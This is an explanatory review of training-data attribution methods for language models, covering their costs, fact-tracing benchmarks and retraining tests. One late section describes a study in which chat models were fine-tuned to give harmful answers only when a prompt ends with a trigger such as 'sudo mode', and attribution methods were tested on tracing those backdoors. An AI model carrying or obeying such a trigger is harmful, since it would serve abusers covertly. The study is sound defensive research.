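*GraSS* (2025) speeds up the projection further by keeping a random subset of the entries and multiplying them by a matrix that is mostly zeros. On a billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it computed and stored gradients about 17% faster than LoGra. The gain is probably small because running the model now takes most of the time.

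### TrackStar

TrackStar, the gradient-based score that Chang and colleagues developed for fact tracing, uses the same kind of projection on an entire pretraining corpus. It turns each training example and each query into a vector:

1. Divide each entry of the loss gradient by √v, where v is the optimiser's running estimate of that parameter's squared gradient.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
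3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is an estimate of the curvature.
4. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. The first step stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. It has to come before the projection because the projection mixes the parameters.

R is the matrix of summed products between the entries of the projected gradients, like ΦᵀΦ in TRAK. Multiplying the training and query vectors by R^(−1/2) before taking their dot product has the same effect as placing R⁻¹ between them, so a program can multiply each training vector in advance and store the result. Chang and colleagues split each vector into 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers, covering different groups of layers, and ignore products between entries in different blocks. This reduces the number of entries in R by a factor of 16 and the work of inverting it by a factor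 of about 256.

They also mix two versions of R, one from training examples and one from queries:

R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_training

The queries share templates such as "is located in the following country:", and without the mixture, passages that resemble the template would rank highly whatever the fact. The mixture weakens the 1,000 or so directions, out of 65,536, that are most common among the queries. However, a new kind of query requires a new R, which then has to be applied to every stored vector. The last step makes the score a cosine, which doesn't measure the size of an effect.

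Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model on. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, which works out to four bytes per number. The researchers don't report the hardware or the time per query. At six operations per parameter per token, computing the gradients would take about 5,300 GPU-hours on an H100, half as much as training the model, because training went through the corpus twice. Reading 87 terabytes at 5 gigabytes per second would take almost five hours, although reading from many drives in parallel could shorten this.

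### Why a larger projection is better, and what it costs

As with TRAK, projecting to too few dimensions makes influential examples hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. After projection to D dimensions, the cosine of two unrelated gradients is typically around 1/√D, which is 0.016 for D = 4,096 and 0.004 for D = 65,536. Among 10 million unrelated examples, the largest cosine arising by chance would be about 0.08 at 4,096 dimensions and 0.02 at 65,536. An example with a true cosine of 0.05 would therefore be lost among unrelated examples at 4,096 dimensions but stand out at 65,536.

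In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running LoGra with three projection sizes on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with 233,000 training sequences. The times are for 487 queries, and a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.

| Numbers per sequence | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| 332,000 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| 1.3 million | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |

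Storage and reading time grow in proportion to D, but each layer's curvature matrix grows with D². Another fourfold increase in D would bring the matrix for each of GPT-2's largest layers to 87 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Chang and colleagues met a similar limit with TrackStar, whose accuracy had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for their two smaller models but was still rising for the largest.

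### LoRIF

LoRIF compresses both the stored gradients and the curvature matrix. It approximates each layer's projected gradient, a d₂ × d₁ matrix, by the product of a column vector and a row vector, which takes d₁ + d₂ numbers to store instead of d₁ × d₂. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a model's loss of safe behaviour back to training documents, uses a simplified version that stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

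This approximation is crude, preserving only 30% to 38% of the projected gradient's squared length on GPT-2. But it saves enough storage to allow a much larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that extra dimensions improved accuracy more than a closer approximation of each gradient did. LoRIF can also store several pairs of u and v per gradient when accuracy matters more than storage.

For the curvature, LoRIF finds the r directions w₁ to w_r along which the training gradients are largest and treats every other direction as having only the damping λ. If sⱼ is the curvature along wⱼ, the score is

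(1/λ) × [g_q·g_m − Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) × (wⱼ·g_q)(wⱼ·g_m)]

where g_q and g_m are the projected gradients of the query and the training example. The first term is a plain dot product. The sum then removes most of the part that lies along steep directions, where sⱼ is much larger than λ. Storing the directions takes r × D numbers instead of D².

The next table compares LoRIF with LoGra. For GPT-2, accuracy is the LDS. For the other models, it is the rise in the probability of the query's answer, in per cent, after one extra training step on the top-ranked examples. The larger models had 1,000 queries each.

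| Model | Method | Accuracy | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LoGra | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoRIF | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoGra, larger projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoRIF, more pairs per gradient | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 0.495 | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
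| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.986 | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.177 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 0.262 | 334 GiB | 223 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.391 | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

The twentyfold saving in storage on OLMo-3-7B comes with slightly lower accuracy. At the highest accuracy on GPT-2, LoRIF uses only 11% less storage than LoGra and answers queries more slowly. EK-FAC scored 0.394 on the same GPT-2 test but took 20 hours. LoRIF scored 0.388 when it kept the projected gradients in full, but storing them took 2,298 GiB. Most of LoRIF's loss of accuracy therefore comes from compressing the gradients rather than the curvature.

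LoRIF does not reduce the work of computing the gradients. For OLMo-3-7B, preparation took about 68 hours with LoGra and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF on one H200 GPU, even though Li and colleagues cut every example to 1,024 tokens. Preparation for Apertus-70B took 180 to 200 hours on two H200s. With the larger projection on OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's faster queries make up for its longer preparation only after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries.

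### DataInf for LoRA fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each layer. At rank 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 163,840 trainable parameters instead of 67 million, so its gradients are small without projection. The curvature matrix is still too large to invert easily.

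Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid the inversion by swapping two operations. An influence function averages the products ggᵀ over all training gradients g, adds damping and inverts the result. DataInf inverts each example's damped matrix first and averages the inverses. Each of these inverses has a simple formula:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × [I − ggᵀ/(λ + ‖g‖²)]

When the calculation needs only dot products between gradients, compute for a layer with D parameters and n training examples grows with nD, instead of the nD² + D³ required to build and invert the exact matrix. Memory use grows with D instead of D².

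But the swap changes the result, sometimes by a lot. Suppose half of the training gradients point along one direction with squared length 100, the rest are perpendicular to it, and λ = 1. The exact curvature along that direction is 50 + 1, so an influence function divides by 51. DataInf instead averages the inverses 1/101 and 1 to get 0.505, which amounts to dividing by only about 2. DataInf therefore barely reduces the weight of directions that many examples share, and its scores can be close to a plain dot product. This may help explain why it did worse than BM25 in the search for toxic examples described earlier.

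Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on DataInf's error that grows with the square of a layer's parameter count, so they recommend the method for LoRA, which trains few parameters per layer. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact influence function than those of LiSSA or a gradient dot product. The correlation generally fell as they raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 4, as the bound suggests. When used with LoRA, DataInf can attribute behaviour only to the fine-tuning data, because the LoRA parameters did not exist during pretraining.

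### The methods on the same hardware

Most published running times were measured with different models, GPUs and code. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several methods on the same workload.

dattri-LLM gets much of its speed from choosing how to represent each gradient. It can keep the vectors a and δ for every token, or multiply them out into a full matrix. For the layer above and sequences of 512 tokens, comparing two gradients through their vectors takes about 5.4 billion multiplications. Building a full matrix takes 34 billion, but each comparison after that takes only 67 million. Keeping the vectors therefore takes less computation for up to six queries, and building the matrix takes less for seven or more. The library estimates the computation for both options at each layer and picks the one that needs less. This choice doesn't change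 the scores.

The following times are for 1,024 training sequences and 16 queries on Pythia-410M, using one A40 GPU. The projected versions shrink a and δ to 64 numbers each, as LoGra does.

| Method | Projected: seconds | Memory | Full size: seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 40 | 13 GB | 58 | 31 GB |
| K-FAC | 55 | 18 GB | 153 | 34 GB |
| EK-FAC | 59 | 18 GB | 230 | 38 GB |

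At full size, EK-FAC takes four times as long as the dot product. After projection, it takes one and a half times as long, so there is little reason to leave out the curvature to save time. Running time also depends on the attribution library. Full-size EK-FAC took 360 seconds in Kronfluence and 461 in Bergson. Kronfluence used less memory than dattri-LLM.

Liu and colleagues also compared running time with accuracy. They trained three models for 16 steps on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. Each cell below gives the rank correlation between scores and actual changes in loss, followed by the time to score 64 queries on one B200 GPU. A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed. AdamW-influence, the optimiser-aware method described earlier, used either all parameters or ten random sets per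 layer.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, sets of 512 | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
| AdamW-influence, sets of 8,192 | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845, 1,137 s | – | – |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
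| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 s | – | – |

AdamW-influence with the larger sets is the most accurate method that fits all three models, and it is fast. But it needs records from the training run, which the developer of a finished model may not have kept. TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC ran in Bergson, so their running times partly reflect that library. For full-size EK-FAC on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Bergson took ten times as long as dattri-LLM and reached almost the same correlation.

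dattri-LLM can also run projected EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model, at 5.6 sequences per second on four H200 GPUs. At that rate, 10 million sequences would take about 500 hours. None of these tests includes the reading of a large store of gradients from disk, which took 96% of LoGra's query time in one of Li and colleagues' measurements.

### A sample or the whole corpus

A search can find only the training examples it scores. Choe and colleagues took their billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public dataset that they assume is mostly in Llama 3's training data. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the sample is equivalent to about one token in 15,000. A sample this small can show what kind of text influences an answer, but it will almost certainly miss any particular document. Li and colleagues scored every supervised fine-tuning example for two models, shortening the long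 ones, but none of the pretraining data. Of the runs below, only TrackStar's on C4 covers a whole pretraining corpus.

The table lists runs on models with at least 7 billion parameters and at least a million sequences. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Method | Model size | Text scored | Hardware | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | sample of at least 10 million pretraining sequences | – | no training gradients | about 1,100 GPU-hours per batch (estimate for an H100) |
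| EK-FAC, Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | sample of 1 billion tokens | one A100 | 89 GB, curvature only | 11,300 hours for 256 queries (their estimate) |
| LoGra, Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | sample of 1 billion tokens | one A100 | 3.5 TB | about 1.8 hours for 256 queries (from measured speed) |
| TrackStar, Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | all 365 million pretraining passages | – | 87 TB | – |
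| LoGra, Li and colleagues | 7 billion | all 2.2 million fine-tuning examples | one H200 | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes for 1,000 queries |
| LoRIF, Li and colleagues | 7 billion | all 2.2 million fine-tuning examples | one H200 | 81 to 647 GiB | 0.6 to 8 minutes for 1,000 queries |
| LoGra, Li and colleagues | 70 billion | all 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | two H200s for the gradients | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes for 1,000 queries |
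| LoRIF, Li and colleagues | 70 billion | all 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | two H200s for the gradients | 334 to 1,335 GiB | 4 to 14 minutes for 1,000 queries |

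## Do the methods find the documents that taught a fact?

Searching a whole corpus is useful only if the documents that matter rank near the top. Researchers can test this with fact tracing, the task of finding the training documents that state or teach a fact the model recalls. The test is convenient because they can often tell which documents state the fact. Plain text search has usually beaten attribution methods at finding the documents that state it, but retraining experiments suggest that a model's answer often depends more on other documents.

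### The FTRACE-TREX benchmark

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE-TREX, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. Its training examples come from summaries of Wikipedia articles in which each sentence is labeled with the facts it states. For each fact, one example hides the subject and another hides the object, and the model learns to fill the gap, which gives about 1.56 million training examples. Each of the 31,479 queries is a sentence built from a template that tests one of these facts, and an average of 83 training examples state that fact.

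A pretrained model has already learned some of these facts. Akyürek and colleagues therefore fine-tuned mT5-base, an encoder-decoder language model, and tested attribution on the facts it seemed to learn during fine-tuning. They counted a fact as learned if the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but ranked first afterwards.

The benchmark's score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each query q, rank_q is the position of the first sentence in a method's ranking that states the fact. With Q queries,

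MRR = (1/Q) × Σ 1/rank_q

If the first correct sentences for three queries are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Only the first correct sentence for each query counts, so a method can score 1 even if it ranks all the other correct sentences last.

To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a few hundred candidates per query: all the examples that state the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. On the full training set, BM25 would get the same score and the other methods could only do worse.

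BM25 had the highest MRR, at 0.776. Comparing the fine-tuned model's hidden states gave 0.643, and TracIn gave 0.486. TracIn's score rose to 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had seen any of the fine-tuning examples. Those checkpoints can't reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning, so the higher score is probably due to similarity between texts.

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the benchmark put gradient methods at a disadvantage. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of the "new" facts before fine-tuning, leaving little information about them in the fine-tuning gradients. They call this problem saturation. The queries and training sentences also share many words, which helps BM25. Their second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, avoids both problems by using random facts about invented entities, whose names vary between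 forms such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn's MRR was 1.00 and BM25's was 0.877.

### Stating a fact and causing a model to learn it

In 2023, TRAK's developers used FTRACE-TREX to test attribution methods on a smaller model, mT5-small. The MRR was 0.42 for TRAK, 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. To test whether the top-ranked documents had affected what the model learned, they chose 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. They removed either the documents with the highest TRAK scores, BM25's best matches or every document labelled as stating one of the facts, then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the remaining documents.

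| Documents removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| BM25's best matches | 10% |
| All documents labelled as stating the facts | 12% |

The model could still answer most of the questions after every sentence labelled as stating the answer was removed from its training data. This may be because some of the labels are wrong or missing. The model may also combine facts. It can learn from one document that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, although neither says which country has the largest pyramid. Or it may learn a pattern of wording, as when a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian helps it guess that a person from Korea is Korean. Documents like these contribute to the answer but don't corroborate it, because they don't state it.

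Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four changes in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They computed TRAK scores from one model instead of ten and left formatting tokens out of the scores. They also removed the same number of documents for every method. The original procedure removed the top 500 documents for each fact, and because these lists overlap, the total differs between methods. In their runs, it ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 documents. Finally, they measured the fall from models retrained with nothing removed, which answered only about 86% of such questions correctly because training runs differ. The original experiment measured it from the first fine-tuned model, which answered all 50 questions correctly.

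If the 2023 models varied as much, retraining alone could explain the falls of 10% and 12%. TRAK's 34% fall is too large for that, so the 2023 result is still evidence that TRAK found documents that mattered.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts using their 8-billion-parameter model. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact, and then all 365 million passages of the C4 corpus. C4 has no labels, so another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. A manual check found that about 12% of its judgements were wrong.

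Besides the MRR, the table shows how much the probability of the correct answer rises, on average, after one extra training step on one of a method's top ten results.

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: rise | C4: MRR | C4: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Text embedding | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without its curvature matrix | 0.300 | 0.71% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
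| TrackStar without its curvature matrix or scaling to length 1 | – | – | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| TRAK, one model | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |

BM25 text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. TrackStar still ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten, out of 365 million candidates, for 51.5% of the facts. Without scaling gradients to length 1, the ranking filled up with long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients.

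The extra training step is a better test of influence than MRR, but it favours TrackStar, because the step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient and TrackStar compares gradients. The test also starts from the finished model. If a passage taught the model a fact early in pretraining, its gradient may be small by the end, and training on it again would change little. A small rise therefore doesn't show that the passage was unimportant when the model first trained on it.

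TRAK's score depended heavily on how many sentences it had to search. With only about 300 distractors per query, as in the earlier studies, Chang and colleagues' version had an MRR of 0.401, close to the 2023 result. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001.

Many of TrackStar's top passages were related to the fact without stating it. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten results stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about a person may guess from associations between names and places. Other results were unrelated to the fact. When the fact was that Cadillac originated in Detroit,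 the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on passages that state a fact. The rise could also mean that the gradients of better models make such passages easier to recognise.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can't be certain where a model learned a real fact. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which Yu and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this problem by using LoRA fine-tuning to teach invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

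One task teaches the model new functions, each of which always returns the same value. Documents of about 140 words, written in styles such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet, explain, for example, that the function f2 always returns v2. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", a phrasing that never appears in these documents. The function names and values are new tokens, so they can't have appeared in pretraining. The other task teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue only if it has a red strap.

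Yu and colleagues varied N, the number of documents per fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method places in its top N. The table shows recall for 50 invented functions. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
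| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repetition makes attribution harder in principle too, because leave-one-out effects shrink when many documents teach the same fact. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when N was 1 and only four times when N was 50. Much of TRAK's decline also disappears with a larger projection.

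With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when Yu and colleagues doubled the number of functions from 50 to 100. EK-FAC is therefore an exception to their conclusion that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact.

They also added one distractor for every document, a single line that copies the query's wording and gives the right answer, but for a different function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". With distractors, TRAK's recall was at most 0.01, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. On the rule task, EK-FAC had the highest average recall of any gradient method, at 0.19.

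BM25 scored at least 0.89 with distractors and 1.00 on the rule task. The tasks are easy for it because the query and the right documents share a unique function name or the words for an object's properties. Its success shows that the gradient scores fail to reflect obvious evidence in the documents, but BM25 might not do as well if the documents used different words.

### Why the gradient scores miss the evidence

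Yu and colleagues found the cause by dividing each document's score among its tokens. As in the derivation of TRAK, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a token is, up to sign, its log-odds gradient times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. If the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the loss gradient is therefore only 1% of the log-odds gradient. After fine-tuning, the model often predicts the tokens that state the fact with high confidence, so the most relevant part of the document contributes very little to the loss gradient.

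Averaging over the document's tokens then dilutes the remaining signal. A document about an invented function has around 240 tokens, and only a few of them name the answer. Short documents have an advantage because their average includes fewer irrelevant tokens.

The first fix is to use log-odds gradients, which removes the factor of 1 − p. The second is to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, usually the top ten. Both can be necessary, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

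- **Fact document:** 200 tokens. Four name the answer, each with a log-odds score of 5 and a probability of 0.99. The rest score 0.01 each, with a probability of 0.5.
- **Unrelated document:** 200 tokens, each with a score of 0.02 and a probability of 0.5.
- **Distractor:** 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. One names the answer and scores 5, and the rest score 0.01 each.

| Document | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top four tokens |
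|---|---|---|---|
| Fact document | 0.006 | 0.11 | 5.00 |
| Unrelated document | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Distractor | 0.085 | 0.43 | 1.26 |

The fact document ranks last under cross-entropy. It ranks above the unrelated document under log-odds, but above the short distractor only when the average leaves out most of its own tokens.

The gradient dot product behaved similarly in one of the trained models, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Its recall was 0.01 with neither fix, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only log-odds and 1.00 with both. Across all the tasks, the two fixes together raised average recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the gradient dot product, and the gains for four other methods fell between these. EK-FAC reached a recall of 1.00 on the functions, even with distractors, and 0.55 on the rules.

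TrackStar's recall with distractors was still only 0.13. Yu and colleagues think this is because TrackStar scales each document's gradient to length 1, which probably favours short documents, but they didn't test this.

The diagnosis also doesn't explain why TRAK gets worse as N rises. TRAK can't select the top ten tokens because its projection mixes all the tokens together. Leaving out TRAK's factor of 1 − p gives the log-odds version, but that version's recall still fell from 0.89 to 0.07, so a larger projection helped TRAK much more than the change of loss did.

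Using log-odds also means that the score is no longer the influence function for the model's training loss, which is cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a token with a probability of 0.99 has little effect on the parameters at the end of training. The log-odds score may work better because the token had a much larger effect earlier, before the model had learned the fact. This would be another case of the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues described.

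### Testing the fixes by retraining

To test whether the fixes also help with real facts, Yu and colleagues returned to FTRACE-TREX and mT5-small. They chose 50 facts stated in 11,522 training examples. For each method, they removed that many examples according to its ranking and retrained the model. The table shows how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell, in percentage points, compared with models retrained on all the data. The last two columns show the version of each method that caused the largest fall.

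| Method | As published | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, one model | 8 | 40 | – | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 | 28% | 14 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 | 18% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | – | 76% | 2 |
| All labelled examples | 9 | – | – | 100% | 1 |

Using log-odds improved all three gradient methods, while choosing the top ten tokens made little difference. Removing the documents found with log-odds scores also changed what the model learned, which shows that these documents affected the model and didn't just look relevant.

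This comparison supports the main conclusion of the 2023 experiment without that experiment's uneven removals and misleading baseline. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected did five times as much damage as removing all the examples labelled as stating the facts, even though EK-FAC's selection included only 28% of the labelled examples. However, removing the examples selected by TRAK's original formula did no more damage than removing the labelled ones. The 2023 experiment averaged over ten models, which probably explains some of the difference between the two experiments.

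Removing the documents EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kind as the 50, meaning those with the same relation, such as a person's place of birth. Some of EK-FAC's top documents therefore probably teach the model how to answer a type of question. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points.

The correction may matter less for pretraining data. In CATT, the average of 1 − p over the tokens of a memorised document could be below 0.01. Chang and colleagues found averages between 0.6 and 1 for the Wikipedia sentences they searched, so this factor made little difference to TRAK's rankings. They also got better results from ordinary loss gradients than from log-odds gradients, although their log-odds version applied TRAK's correction to whole examples instead of single tokens.

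### Removing a fact or grammatical pattern before pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues applied the controlled approach to pretraining in November 2026. They compared GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. They tested attribution only on queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, since the first model presumably learned the answers from those sentences.

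They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". This cancels the influence of whatever the two versions share. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the pattern or, for facts, the names of both entities. The table shows the highest precision that any of three attribution methods reached on the largest models.

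| What the filter removed | Example | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |
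| Facts, in a corpus of open texts | "Paris is in France" | 19% | 15% | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 21% | 17% | 26% |

K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar had the highest on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, since the query contains the exact word to look for, and matched the best attribution method on "which" questions. It did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. But ranking by differences puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so matches on "Paris" cancel out. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences using only the correct version.

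For facts, a precision of 26% is far better than chance, because the search covered more than 5 million sentences and very few of them name both entities. Still, most of the top sentences did not state the fact. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% and overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

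Sentences with only one of the names may still have helped the model. Frequent mentions of France make "France" a more likely answer to any question about a country, even if the sentences never mention Paris. The filtering experiment removed all sentences naming both entities, and those naming only one if that entity was not very common, yet accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. This suggests that models don't need sentences naming both entities to answer many of these questions. Some answers improved. For example, removing mentions of Warsaw made the model less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

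A concurrent study of 15 grammatical patterns, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found evidence that sentences can help a model learn a pattern they don't contain. Removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain their model without the top-ranked sentences that name only one entity, so they can't say how many of those helped it learn the fact and how many were ranked highly by mistake.

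## How well do the scores predict what happens when language models are retrained?

Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest made mT5-small forget facts. The evidence is much less favourable for larger models and broader behaviours. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests.

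### The case against influence functions

Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on data in which every example belonged to a known group. They then checked whether a method's top-ranked example came from the same group as the query.

In one task, 20 harmful answers were hidden among harmless ones. In three others, the groups were emotions, ways of transforming a sentence, and types of arithmetic problem. In the last, the models learned to give harmful answers only when a prompt ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode", and the groups were the different triggers. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B as a percentage.

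| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Five emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

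A random ranking puts a harmful example first 8% of the time when 8% of the examples are harmful. The gradient dot product did so 0.1% of the time, probably because a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for almost every query. In one published case, both LiSSA and the dot product attributed instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

Accuracy overstates how well hidden states work because it counts only the top-ranked example. For Mistral-7B, with 8% harmful data, ranking by hidden states put a harmful example first 96% of the time, but only 16% of the top 20 examples were harmful, compared with 11% for the dot product.

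Like the search for toxic examples, this test scores methods on finding similar examples rather than influential ones, which favours hidden states. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method selected. Selecting by hidden states gave better training data for emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This shows which examples are useful for training, but not the effect of removing them from the full dataset.

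### Which of the causes apply to EK-FAC?

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, but they give three reasons why influence functions should fail on language models in general.

The first is error in the inverse-Hessian step. They argue that when few directions have any curvature, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, so the score reduces to a gradient dot product. Their proof expands the inverse as a series that converges only if the curvature is below λ in every direction, which having few curved directions doesn't guarantee. Also, with the Gauss-Newton matrix, every training gradient lies within the curved directions, so the flat ones don't affect the scores.

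If a layer has 1,000 directions, of which 9 have curvature 100, 100 have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 0, the average curvature is 1. The damping rule of Grosse and colleagues, which Li and colleagues say they also used, then sets λ to 0.1. The inverse divides by 100.1 along the first group and by 1.1 along the second, a 91-fold difference, whereas a dot product weights both groups equally.

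The argument explains the results for LiSSA and DataInf, the two approximations they tested, better than it explains EK-FAC. They ran LiSSA for only ten steps. With a step size suited to the steepest direction, ten steps amplify the flattest direction at most 11 times as much as the steepest, which helps explain why LiSSA's results nearly match the dot product's. DataInf's scores can also stay close to a dot product. EK-FAC has errors too, but it doesn't reduce to a dot product, and in the retraining test on mT5-small, the examples it selected had a far larger effect than those the dot product selected.

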